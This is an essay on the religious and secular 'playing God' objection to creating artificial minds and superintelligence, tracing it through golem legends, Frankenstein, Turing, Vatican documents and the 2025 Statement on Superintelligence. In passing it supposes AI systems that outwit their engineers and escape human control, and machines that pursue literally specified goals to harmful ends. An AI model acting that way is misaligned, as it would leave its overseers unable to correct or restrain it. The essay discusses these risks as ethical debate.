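# The "playing God" objection to creating artificial minds and superintelligence

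## What the charge says, and the stories of the golem and Frankenstein

People who raise the "playing God" objection say that anyone who builds artificial minds or superintelligence takes on a role that is not theirs. Some mean that the role belongs to God, while others have no God in mind and mean that humans cannot safely fill it. An artificial mind here is a machine that thinks or has experiences, whether or not it surpasses people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

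The phrase "playing God" covers at least four charges, and a person can accept one while rejecting the rest. Usurpation is the charge that the power to make life or mind is reserved to God, so a laboratory that built a conscious machine would do wrong even if the machine harmed no one. Idolatry is the charge that people will treat something they made as a substitute for God, as when users let a chatbot decide what they should believe and whom they should forgive. Overreach is the charge that the makers lack the knowledge, control or goodness the work requires, as when a company trains a system that can outwit its engineers before anyone knows how to restrain it. Abandonment is the charge that a maker fails the being it has made, as a firm would if it built a machine that could suffer and neglected it when sales fell.

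An answer to one charge may not answer another. Proof that a machine was safe, for example, would answer most of the overreach charge but not the usurpation charge. Not all religious people accept the usurpation charge. Many instead hold a view called co-creation, which says that humans can share in God's creative work by making things. This view is at least as old as the medieval literature on the golem.

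Critics of AI most often use the stories of the golem and Frankenstein, though clergy also turn to the Tower of Babel. The phrase "playing God" appears in neither the Talmud nor Mary Shelley's novel, so readers have to work out which charge, if any, each text supports.

### The golem

A golem is a figure, usually of a man, that a maker shapes from earth and brings to life with holy names and combinations of letters. Gershom Scholem, the historian who founded the modern academic study of Jewish mysticism, sets out the order of the versions in the Jewish Virtual Library's encyclopedia entry *Golem*. The moral that most people now attach to the golem belongs to the latest version.

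The earliest of these stories is a few lines in the Babylonian Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law and lore that took shape by about 600. In tractate Sanhedrin (65b), the fourth-century sage Rava teaches that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and cites Isaiah's remark that sins separate people from God. In the translation in the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Rava then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. Zeira concludes that a colleague made the man and tells the creature, "Return to your dust!" Two other rabbis meet every Sabbath eve to study the Book of Creation, a short work on the power of letters. A calf comes into being for them, and they eat it.

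Nobody in the passage rebukes Rava. It presents the man and the calf as evidence that the righteous have some of the power to create, which sin keeps from other human beings. Zeira sends the man back to dust after he fails to speak, but gives no sign of thinking that Rava should not have tried. There are some grounds for reading disapproval into the story. The surrounding discussion concerns forms of sorcery punishable by stoning, and in an older English version of *Sanhedrin 65* Zeira says "Thou art a creature of the magicians", where a warmer translation of the same Aramaic word is "colleagues". But two folios later, in a passage that appears in Sefaria's *Magic and Miracles in the Talmud*, the sage Abaye sorts magic into acts punished by stoning, acts that are forbidden but carry no penalty, and acts that are permitted from the start, such as the rabbis' creation of the calf. He does not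 rule on Rava's man, so permission for the man remains an inference, though nothing in either passage contradicts it.

The word "golem" acquired its fixed meaning only in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, among a circle of German Jewish pietists, the Hasidei Ashkenaz, for whom making one was a ritual. The participants shaped virgin soil and walked around it as in a dance while combining letters with the Name of God. When they walked the other way and recited the letters in reverse, the figure sank back into the soil. Scholem thought the ritual was symbolic, an ecstatic exercise that marked the culmination of a course of study. The golem has no work to do in the early sources, and Scholem described its purpose as "purely psychic" in a longer essay quoted in the Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems*.

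An objection does appear in a medieval legend. In *Golems and God*, Moshe Idel, another historian of Kabbalah, who disagrees with Scholem about much of this material, dates the legend to between the eighth and eleventh centuries. Abraham studies the Book of Creation alone, understands nothing, and hears a heavenly voice ask, "Are you trying to set yourself up as my equal?" God is accusing him of usurpation, but instead of forbidding the study, he tells Abraham to find a partner.

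Further on, the prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira study the book for three years, and a man appears before them. He has the Hebrew words for "the Lord God is truth" on his forehead and a knife in his hand. He scrapes off the first letter of *emet*, "truth", leaving *met*, "dead". When Jeremiah asks why, the man tells a parable about a builder so skilled that people made him their king, until others learned his trade and the people went over to them. He says the same will happen to God: "They will desert Him who created you and turn [instead] to you." The man then explains how to unmake him, and falls to dust. A mid-thirteenth-century Kabbalist retold the story with an architect whose pupils undercut him, charging six groats for what he did for a thaler. In that version, Jeremiah concludes that scholars should study these matters to know the Creator's power, but should not put them into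 practice.

Scholem read the altered inscription as the sentence "God is dead" and thought it anticipated Nietzsche. Idel disagrees, arguing that "Truth" is a name of God in the biblical verse, so the erasure need not leave a statement about God. He adds that the builder in the parable loses his followers but stays alive, and only the golem dies. Idel's reading fits the parable better, although a medieval reader who saw "Lord God" beside "dead" may well have been as startled as Scholem was.

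On either reading, the charge is closer to idolatry than to usurpation. Jeremiah and Ben Sira do not intend to rival God, but the golem expects people who see their success to worship them. In a related fourteenth-century text, included in Sefaria's source collection *Golems, Gender, and Magic*, Adam's grandson Enosh shapes a clod into a golem to show how God formed Adam, and the onlookers take the figure itself for their god.

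Idel thinks the prohibition entered Jewish tradition from outside. An Arabic book on magic and farming, the *Nabatean Agriculture*, has a similar story about a sorcerer who made a man that could neither speak nor think, and a king who forbade him to make another in case it corrupted the faith of the masses. Some Kabbalists later dropped the prohibition. Isaac of Acre, writing around 1300, taught that Jeremiah and Ben Sira were able to draw a speaking soul down into their creature from a higher world because their own souls were perfect. This is a strong form of co-creation, and it is one reason Idel rejects, as a general account, Scholem's remark that the golem-maker is "in some sense competing with God's creation of Adam". Idel's example of someone openly competing with God is Simon Magus, the sorcerer of early Christian writings, who boasts of having made a boy out of air, "a much nobler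 work than God the Creator".

Stories of a golem running out of control came later. In the fifteenth century, German Jews began to tell of golems that served their makers. According to Scholem, the golem that grows until it threatens the household first appears in stories about Elijah, rabbi of Chelm, who died in 1583. Elijah's descendant Jacob Emden, whose account is also in the Sefaria collection, heard from his father that the golem kept growing until Elijah feared it would destroy the universe. Elijah pulled the holy name from its forehead, and the golem scarred his face as it broke apart. Storytellers moved the tale to Judah Loew of Prague only in the second half of the eighteenth century, well over a hundred years after his death, and Scholem found no basis for it in Loew's life.

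As the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* retells the story, Loew forgets one Friday to put the golem to rest for the Sabbath. The golem swells and rampages until Loew tears the name from its mouth. The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* traces the best-known modern form of the story to a 1909 forgery by Rabbi Yudl Rosenberg, who pretended to be working from a manuscript three centuries old.

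Jeremiah's golem, in the medieval story, is dangerous because it is so good that people will forget God. In later stories such as Loew's, Idel observes, the danger comes from the imperfection of the magician and his product. Loew's mistake was to forget something on a Friday afternoon. The fault in these later stories is overreach, which would trouble an atheist just as much. None of these makers asks what he might owe the golem. When Emden and his father considered its standing in religious law, they asked whether it could count toward the ten men required for public prayer, and ruled that it could not.

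### Frankenstein

The title page of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* raises the question of what a maker owes his creation. Its epigraph comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where the fallen Adam asks God, "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould Me man?"

In Mary Shelley's novel, published in 1818, the student Victor Frankenstein assembles a man from dead bodies, but when it opens its eyes he finds it hideous and runs out of the room. The creature learns to speak by listening to a family through a wall, but when it approaches them, they drive it away. By the time it confronts Victor in the Alps, it has killed his young brother, which it does not deny. It complains that Victor gave it life and then deserted it. It tells him that it ought to have been his Adam, demands that he do his duty by it, and offers to do its own duty in return. The study guide SparkNotes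 interprets the novel's epigraph as expressing the same grievance, ill will toward Victor for leaving his creature in a hostile world.

So the 1818 text mainly supports the charge of abandonment, though it contains others. Victor wants to be worshipped, since he daydreams about a new species that will bless him as its creator. The subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*, recalls the Titan who stole fire from the gods. Overreach enters when Victor starts work on a female companion, then tears her to pieces for fear that the pair will breed a race dangerous to humanity. But when he reviews his conduct on his deathbed, he does not accuse himself of trespassing on God's domain. He grants that he had a duty to secure his creature's happiness as far as he could, but argues that he owed still more to his own species.

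Shelley came much nearer to that accusation thirteen years later. In the introduction to the revised edition of 1831, she described the waking dream from which the book grew, in which a pale student kneels beside the thing he has put together and it stirs. She wrote that any human endeavour "to mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world" would have a frightful effect. "Mock" could mean imitate or deride, and in either sense she presents the attempt itself as a horrifying usurpation, even before the student deserts what he has made. A London play had already retold the story in 1823 under the title *Presumption*. The introduction also keeps the older charge of desertion, since the student flees from his handiwork and hopes that the spark of life will go out if he leaves it alone. A critic who cites *Frankenstein* against the bare act of making a mind is relying more on Shelley's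 later gloss than on the plot.

The literary scholar Anne Mellor, reading *Frankenstein* from a feminist perspective, describes it as a book about "what happens when a man tries to procreate without a woman". On that reading, Victor creates a child by unnatural means and then refuses to be its father. Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the founding paper on machine intelligence, also compares making a mind to having a child, but does so to reassure readers.

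### Turing's reply

In 1950 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid the theoretical foundations of the computer, published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in the philosophical journal *Mind*. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could pass for a human in typed conversation, and then worked through nine objections. The first, the theological objection, is that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no other animal and no machine, so neither animals nor machines can think.

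As it stands, this argument concludes that a thinking machine is impossible, so it does not accuse anyone of playing God by building one. Turing did not accept its premises, but he answered it in theological terms. He pointed out that it seriously limits God's omnipotence. Surely, he argued, God could give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, presumably along with a brain improved enough to use it, and the same should hold for a machine.

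Usurpation comes up only at this point. Turing anticipated that a believer might find machines with souls irreverent, and replied that people who build them would no more usurp God's power of creating souls than people who have children do. In both cases, humans provide a home for a soul that God creates. Six and a half centuries earlier, Isaac of Acre had similarly described Jeremiah as drawing a soul down from above instead of making one. Turing added that theological arguments did not impress him much, since the scriptural case against Copernicus had proved wrong.

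Turing's reply answers the charge of usurpation well, on its own terms. If only God makes souls, then no engineer can take that power from Him, and a machine that has a soul has it by God's gift. A believer can still resist the comparison between engineers and parents. In Genesis God commands human beings to be fruitful, but no verse commands them to build computers, so parents have a permission that engineers may lack. The reply also defends only those builders who think they are providing a dwelling for a soul that God makes. An engineer who claims to have made the mind itself, without God's help, is in the position of Simon Magus.

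Turing's reply does not answer the other charges, and it makes one of them worse. Jeremiah's golem feared what the public would do, and that fear does not depend on whether its makers had trespassed on God's power. The reply also fails to answer the charge of overreach. Parents bring into the world beings they neither design nor fully control, but a child grows up with ordinary human powers among adults who can restrain it, which a superintelligence by definition would not. Turing comes closest to discussing overreach in his second objection, the "heads in the sand" view that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful and that we should hope such machines cannot exist. He thought this view needed no refutation and joked that its holders might find consolation in the transmigration of souls, which does not address the worry about consequences.

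Comparing the building of a thinking machine to having a child strengthens the charge of abandonment. Parents owe their children a great deal because the children did not ask to exist. If the comparison holds, Frankenstein's creature has a strong complaint against Victor for abandoning it, and an abandoned machine might have one against its makers.

### Wiener's golem

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague. He focused on three developments that seemed to him to touch on religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the division of labour between machines and people. He knew that some readers would find it blasphemous to discuss God and machines together.

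Wiener's example of learning was Arthur Samuel's program for playing draughts, which improved with practice until it could beat Samuel. Wiener compared this with the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which God contends with the Devil, a being He created. If a maker can lose a real game to the thing he made, then making it doesn't guarantee that he can govern it. Wiener used the theology to think about power between makers and their products, and the problem he saw was overreach much more than usurpation.

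Wiener compared goal-seeking machines to the magic in old tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory. A machine will likewise deliver what its owners specified, including whatever they forgot to rule out. Wiener argued that people had survived their own badly framed goals largely because they lacked the means to achieve them fully. Better machines remove that protection. The Prague golem fits this worry only loosely, since Loew gave no foolish order and merely forgot to switch it off, but later writers have conflated the two. The Atlanta Jewish Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?* uses a golem that follows orders without common sense to explain the alignment problem, the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

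Wiener also described a secular form of idolatry. He wrote scornfully of "gadget worshipers", who admire machines for being free of human limits and like to hand them decisions, especially dangerous ones, to avoid responsibility for them. They defer to a computer because they do not fully understand it and assume it must be objective.

Scholem was more cheerful in June 1965, when he spoke at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot at the dedication of a new computer. He had persuaded its builders to name it Golem Aleph. According to the National Library of Israel, he doubted that the golem of Prague could have corrected its mistakes, and congratulated the engineers because their computer seemed able, in some ways, to learn and improve itself. Wiener thought Samuel's program had beaten Samuel because it could learn. Scholem also made a request of the new golem and its creator: "develop peacefully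 and don't destroy the world".

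## Catholic teaching from the Rome Call to Magnifica humanitas, and other clergy

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's institute for bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian ministry of innovation. The short declaration lists six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Accountability means that somebody must always take responsibility for what a machine does. The signatories also promised to ask for AI that serves every person and is not built solely for profit or to gradually replace people at work.

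A secular regulator could have written all of this. The full text says that technological progress "affirms the brilliance of the human race" and depends on its ethical integrity. A church that thought engineers were trespassing on God's territory would hardly praise their brilliance or invite two of the largest software companies to sign with it. In January 2023 Jewish and Muslim representatives also signed, including Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weisz of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's council and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which the jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah leads. The three faiths could agree on how companies should behave without first agreeing on whether anyone may build a mind, a question the six principles do not address.

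### Idolatry in *Antiqua et Nova*

Five years later, in January 2025, the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture took up the theology in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note issued with Pope Francis's approval. Most of its 117 paragraphs deal with practical matters such as schools, hospitals and weapons. The phrase "playing God" does not appear in it. Four paragraphs near the end (104 to 107) come closest to the objection, and the charge there is idolatry.

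The Vatican observes that some scientists and futurists hope for artificial general intelligence, a system that would match or surpass human intelligence. It adds that as society loses touch with the transcendent, some people look to AI for meaning or fulfilment, which on the Catholic view only communion with God can give. Putting something humans have made in God's place is idolatry, which Scripture forbids. The Vatican cites the story of the golden calf, among other passages.

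AI may also be more seductive than the older idols. The psalmist mocked idols that had mouths but could not speak, while a chatbot speaks, or at least seems to. The Vatican cites here a verse in Revelation in which a false prophet gives breath to the image of a beast so that it can talk.

The Vatican concludes that people who treat AI as a greater Other, with whom they can share their responsibilities, are really deifying humanity and end up enslaved to their own work. It calls AI "but a pale reflection of humanity" because people designed it, trained it on human writing and keep it running with their labour. It also cites a verse from the Book of Wisdom, according to which a man who worships what he has made is better than his idol, because he has had life and it never has.

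In the medieval story, Jeremiah's golem feared that people would desert God for the men who made it. The Vatican expects people to turn to AI itself, but argues that this is much the same as turning to its human makers.

That last step is open to doubt. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a brother may have no particular reverence for humanity, and may have turned to the machine because people had let him down. The step is more convincing as an account of what he is doing, whatever he intends, than of his state of mind. It also relies on the claim that AI is a lesser thing than its makers, yet a superintelligence would not be inferior to them in ability. The verse from Wisdom, however, compares the idol and the man by life, not skill, so the argument can hold however capable machines become, provided they have no inner life.

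The charge of idolatry does not fall mainly on engineers. A company could build the most capable machine in history without idolatry if its users treated it as a tool, though a company that sold its product as an oracle would share the blame. In an earlier passage on loneliness, the Vatican also warns that people who exchange their relationships with God and with each other for interactions with technology risk ending up with a "lifeless image".

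### Co-creation and its limits

The same document ends by placing technological progress within God's plan for creation (117). On this view, an engineer who builds well is doing what God wants. The Vatican introduces the idea in the second paragraph by quoting the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, on the "collaboration of man and woman with God in perfecting the visible creation". It also cites the Book of Sirach, in which God gives people skill so that they may glorify Him by using it.

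In the 1990s, the Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner called the human being a "created co-creator", which became the best-known formula for co-creation. He meant that people do make new things, but their existence and abilities come from God, so they cannot claim to be His equals. Catholic teaching similarly holds that only God creates from nothing, while humans work on what already exists.

The Vatican sets limits on co-creation. It denies that every technical advance is real progress, and it requires people to use their abilities for the purposes for which God gave them. So a Catholic can object to a particular AI system as strongly as anyone, but the objection has to concern the system's purpose, how its makers build it, or the picture of the human person they have put into it, and not just the fact that they made something intelligent.

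Several of the note's warnings are about overreach. As AI systems learn more independently, people may lose some of their ability to keep them serving human purposes. The Vatican thinks the danger to humanity's survival that some researchers describe "demands serious attention", but it considers malicious people a more immediate concern than these theoretical risks, citing history's atrocities as evidence. It also worries that a few powerful companies control the main applications. It is more concerned that makers may lack goodness than that they may lack knowledge or control. These warnings don't depend on belief in God, and many atheists accept them.

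### Leo XIV on Babel and Jerusalem

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, issued a document of much greater authority on the subject, an encyclical, which is a formal teaching letter from a pope. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on labour and capital that began modern Catholic social teaching. The Vatican published it ten days later.

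Near the beginning, Leo contrasts the Tower of Babel with Nehemiah's Jerusalem. In Genesis, people who share one language settle on a plain and start building a city and a tower that will reach the heavens, to make a name for themselves. God says that nothing they plan will now be beyond them, and confuses their speech so that they cannot understand each other. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, gets the king's permission to rebuild Jerusalem's ruined walls. He prays, inspects the damage by night, and gives each family or guild a stretch of wall, often opposite its own houses. When the poor complain that the rich are ruining them with debt, he makes the rich give back what they have taken.

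The Babel story on its own can support a charge of usurpation. God's remark sounds like that of a ruler who sees a rival coming, and preachers have often used the story to suggest that humans should not build too high. The comparison with Nehemiah makes that reading much harder to defend, because he was also an ambitious builder. The two projects differ in whom the builders served and whether they thought they answered to anyone. Applying this comparison to an AI company would mean asking about its conduct, including who benefits from its system and who had a say in it.

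Other parts of the encyclical fit this reading. Leo describes innovation as a participation in divine creation, which is the idea of co-creation. He also argues for a slower pace of development. This makes sense as a remedy for overreach, because time can help people understand and govern what they are making, whereas usurpation would call for stopping altogether.

Two phrases in the encyclical suggest otherwise: Leo insists that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed", and he speaks of "Promethean dreams". The first is more plausibly about worth and standing than about performance, since machines passed people at arithmetic long ago and the Vatican had already conceded in a 2025 note that AI can supersede human abilities in many specialized fields. According to the same note, a person's dignity comes from being made in God's image and does not depend on skill, so an unconscious patient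 has as much of it as a mathematician. A superintelligence could then outdo every human at every mental task without surpassing humanity in the sense that matters to the Church. But people whom machines had outdone at everything might no longer be treated as if they had that dignity, which gives Leo a reason to worry about superintelligence even if he is right about worth.

The pope's phrase "Promethean dreams" probably refers to an ambition to escape the human condition. It is the best evidence that Rome makes the charge of usurpation, but the pope had just called innovation a share in God's own creating, so he can hardly mean that innovators have stolen a power that belongs to God. The Vatican had criticized transhumanists, who want technology to free people from their biological limits, for treating the body as an obstacle when it is part of who a person is. This is an accusation of pride,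 and in the terms of *Antiqua et Nova* pride belongs with idolatry, because the proud person worships humanity.

### If the machine did understand

So Rome objects to idolatry, pride and several forms of overreach, but not to making machines. It may still object to making minds. Leo denies that AI has experience or understanding. According to the 2025 note, AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and no AI application can genuinely feel empathy. If that is correct, nobody has made an artificial mind, so nobody can be accused of usurping God's role by making one.

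The Church openly makes the charge of playing God where it believes a person is involved. The Vatican's doctrinal office wrote in *Donum Vitae* (1987), its instruction on reproductive technology, that a researcher who destroys human embryos produced in the laboratory "usurps the place of God". In *Dignitas Personae* (2008), the same office described attempts to engineer a new type of human being as man trying to take the place of his Creator. This language is missing from the argument about AI, and the most likely explanation is that the Church does not believe an AI is a person.

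Much therefore depends on the denial, which the Vatican supports in two ways. Sometimes it cites a present limitation that later systems might overcome, as when it observes that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". At other times it argues from principle that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul, and grows through bodily experience such as illness and reconciliation. In a footnote, it adds that even if a future general intelligence appeared truly intelligent, it would remain merely "functional".

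The claim of principle discounts all behaviour in advance, so no behaviour could refute it, and it is hard to see how the Church would find out if it were wrong. Functionalists, who hold that having a mind consists in having states that play the right roles, will reply that the Church has assumed what it needed to prove. In the Church's favour, a program trained on human writing would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any, so its talk is poor evidence that it has them. That is a reason for doubt, but the Church's claim goes further than doubt.

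If it is wrong, and some machine can feel but not reason, the nearest case in Catholic teaching is an animal. The Catechism allows people to keep animals and use them for work, but forbids making them suffer needlessly. Making such a machine would then be no more a usurpation than breeding a horse. But neglecting or hurting it without good reason would be wrong, which is a modest version of the abandonment charge.

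A machine that could truly understand would pose a much harder problem for Catholic teaching. Catholics believe that God creates every human soul directly, so they could reply, as Turing did, that the engineers would not have made the machine's soul. Yet *Donum Vitae* condemns in vitro fertilization even though the Church thinks the resulting child has a soul from God. It does so partly because the procedure gives technology dominion over a person's origin and destiny. On this view, a child should be begotten rather than manufactured. If this reasoning is sound for children, it also looks sound for thinking machines, which a company would design to a specification, copy, sell and switch off. The usurpation would then lie in claiming mastery over a person. Turing's comparison between engineers and parents would not answer this objection, because the Church does not think all ways of bringing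 a person into the world are alike.

The charge of abandonment would also become pressing. The Vatican tells people to regard AI as a tool and never to misrepresent it as a person. This is good advice if AI is not a person, but otherwise it would train a billion Catholics to ignore someone. *Antiqua et Nova* discusses at length what makers owe to users, workers and the poor, but not what they might owe to the machine.

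### Protestant, Jewish and Muslim views

American evangelicals took a similar position before the Rome Call. In April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories, who included pastors and seminary professors, said that developing AI demonstrates creative abilities unique to human beings, and denied that AI is "worthy of man's hope, worship, or love". They also expected it to surpass many human abilities.

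The statement's signatories affirmed that God alone has the power to create life and that no advance in AI will usurp Him as its Creator. Since they held that this was impossible, they had no need to prohibit it, but they did forbid using technology to usurp the stewardship of the earth that God has entrusted to humanity. An engineer who handed over too much to machines would be giving away a human responsibility, which is nearly the reverse of playing God. Some clergy have since gone further and signed calls to prohibit superintelligence.

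Jewish law offers a more direct permission. Menachem Meiri, a Talmudist in Perpignan who died early in the fourteenth century, commented on the passage in which Abaye permits the rabbis' creation of a calf. He argued that nothing people do by natural means counts as sorcery, even if they learn to produce living creatures without sexual reproduction. His argument extends the permission from holy men to anyone with enough knowledge of natural science. But he was deciding what counts as sorcery, and did not ask whether such a creature might have a mind or what its maker would owe it.

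Joseph Soloveitchik, the leading thinker of American Modern Orthodox Judaism in the twentieth century, described co-creation in psychological terms. In *The Lonely Man of Faith* (1965) he found two Adams in the two creation stories of Genesis. The first, whom God commands to fill the earth and subdue it, is a builder and scientist, and when he reaches for the stars he shows "obedience to rather than rebellion against God". The second is lonely and wants a relationship with God that no achievement can supply. Soloveitchik thought modern people had let the first Adam crowd out the second. His complaint resembles the Vatican's worry about people who seek fulfilment in a machine, and like the Vatican, he did not want people to stop building.

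The charge of usurpation is strongest in the Islamic law on images. In reports that Sunni Muslims regard as authentic, the Prophet Muhammad warns that on the Day of Judgment God will order image-makers to bring their images to life, and they will fail. Al-Nawawi, a jurist in thirteenth-century Syria whose commentaries Muslims still study, concluded that making images of animate beings is a grave sin because it imitates God's creation, though pictures of trees are allowed. The imitation is wrong even if nobody worships the image and it does no harm.

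Al-Nawawi was writing about pictures and figures. A language model has no animal shape, so a Muslim jurist could reasonably classify it with permitted images of trees. But if it is wrong to copy the outside of a living thing, trying to copy the inside might seem worse, and a humanoid robot with a convincing voice would be an even harder case. In the Quran's one story of a permitted maker, Jesus shapes a bird from clay and breathes into it, and it becomes a living bird by God's permission. This is a prophet's miracle, so an engineer can't easily claim the same permission.

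Muslim thought has a version of co-creation too. In a 1923 poem, the philosopher Muhammad Iqbal imagined an argument between God and man. God complains that He made iron and man turned it into swords and guns. Man answers that he made the lamp to light God's night and the cup from God's clay. Iqbal gives man the last word. He admired human creativity, and elsewhere described people as co-workers with God. But the lamps, cups and gardens that man boasts of in the poem have no minds.

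## Ethicists and campaigners against superintelligence

In the debate over genetics, critics accused scientists of acting as God but did not see the organisms they made as divine. In June 1980, days after the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a bacterium that broke down crude oil, Protestant, Jewish and Catholic leaders wrote to President Carter that "those who would play God will be tempted as never before". They feared that some people would use genetics to remake others to fit their own idea of humanity.

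Critics and enthusiasts of superintelligence often use the word "God" for the machine, and see the engineer as summoning a god more than acting as one. The danger is then that engineers may soon have too little power over what they build, whereas a geneticist who plays God has too much power over other creatures. Usurpation therefore matters less in this debate, and overreach and idolatry matter more.

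### "God-like AI" and its believers

The label "God-like AI" reached a wide audience in April 2023, when Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI startups, published an essay in the Financial Times urging companies to slow down. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning of "a force beyond our control or understanding" that could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Hogarth wanted companies to cooperate, spend more on alignment research and accept some government oversight. Two months later the British government chose him to lead its new AI taskforce.

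Hogarth's charge was overreach, but he also wrote that he understood why people wanted to believe in a superhuman intelligence that would solve humanity's biggest problems. The *FT* essay ends with the story of his younger sister, Rosemary, a doctor who learned in 2012 that she had an incurable brain cancer and kept working as long as she could. Her family hoped a new treatment would arrive in time, but she died in 2015.

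Some of the people building AI have used religious language too, with varying seriousness. In November 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Financial Times that the company's one real product was "magic intelligence in the sky", though he may have been joking about cloud computing. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reports that Elon Musk calls superintelligence "basically a digital god". Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church, Way of the Future, to worship a godhead based on AI. He told Wired in 2017 that he didn't know what to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, if not a god. He later closed the church, then announced in 2023 that he was reviving it.

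Levandowski's church is a clear example of what the Vatican calls idolatry. Altman and Musk were talking about power, and a person can call a machine immensely powerful without worshipping it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the best-known campaign document of 2025, does not mention God. The American nonprofit launched the statement, a single sentence with a short preamble, in October. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The preamble lists the signatories' worries, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction.

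The Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters, updated in or after March 2026, shows 134,015 signatures for the Statement. One copy of the Statement's page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The smaller figure is probably older, since the count has grown from the about 15,000 that the institute was advertising soon after the launch.

Religious leaders were among the first to sign, including two American evangelicals, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Moore and Kim. Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary, and said that nobody knows how to control them. Kim wanted people to use AI to relieve suffering and objected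 to a rush to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control". Neither mentioned God or said anything that would identify him as an evangelical.

In the release, Mark Beall, a former US defence official, said that superintelligence without proper safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris". He too attached a condition, so he would presumably object less to a superintelligence that had those safeguards.

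The Statement argues from safety and consent. Someone who believed that only God may make minds would not lift the ban even if scientists agreed that the machine was safe. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed the Statement, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

Russell's description leaves out the demand for public buy-in, which would still apply if superintelligence were safe. Under the Statement, nobody could build a machine the public did not want, even if every scientist trusted it. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable. His complaint is the closest secular equivalent to the charge of usurpation, because he accuses the makers of taking a decision that belongs to someone else. Here, though, the decision belongs to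 the public, which can give or withdraw its permission.

The institute supported this with a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the existing, unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His claim goes further than the poll supports, since people who reject the status quo, or have no opinion of it, may still want their country to develop superintelligence first. The Statement leaves open who would judge when the public had agreed, and which country's public would count.

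Groups that campaign for a pause make much the same demands. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI and a similar group, ControlAI, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the Congress of Christian Leaders and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The Future of Life Institute summarizes the declaration as a demand that AI serve humanity, "not the reverse". The Vatican expressed the same fear when it warned that people could become enslaved to their own work, but the campaigners don't use its theological arguments.

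Other campaigns rely more on arguments about control. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 pledge promoted by popular video creators, calls for a global slowdown because AI is "moving faster than our ability to control it". In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research scientists say they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) criticizes the pursuit of AI that can build itself, which, if it worked, would take over the role of maker from humans.

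The phrase "playing God" does not appear in the Statement or in any of the comments Hardin collected from its signatories. Hogarth did use a religious word, but he used it to describe the machine. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and such a broad coalition can agree about safety much more easily than about religion.

### Machines that might suffer

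These campaigns aim to protect people from machines, but Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, also wants to protect the machines. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it.

Metzinger assumes that any being that can suffer counts morally, and that preventing suffering matters more than adding happiness. He argues that nobody should risk a large increase in the world's suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could cause such an increase, since they might one day far outnumber people, and the increase might be impossible to undo. But there is no good theory of consciousness, and no account of suffering that would apply to a computer as well as to an animal, so nobody can calculate the risk. Metzinger concludes that taking such a large, incalculable risk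 is unethical. He calls the possible increase a second explosion of suffering. Evolution caused the first when it filled the planet with nervous systems that could feel pain.

Machine suffering has little to do with intelligence. A rather stupid machine might suffer intensely, and a ban on superintelligence would not protect it. Metzinger also suspects that companies would find suffering commercially attractive if it made their systems learn faster.

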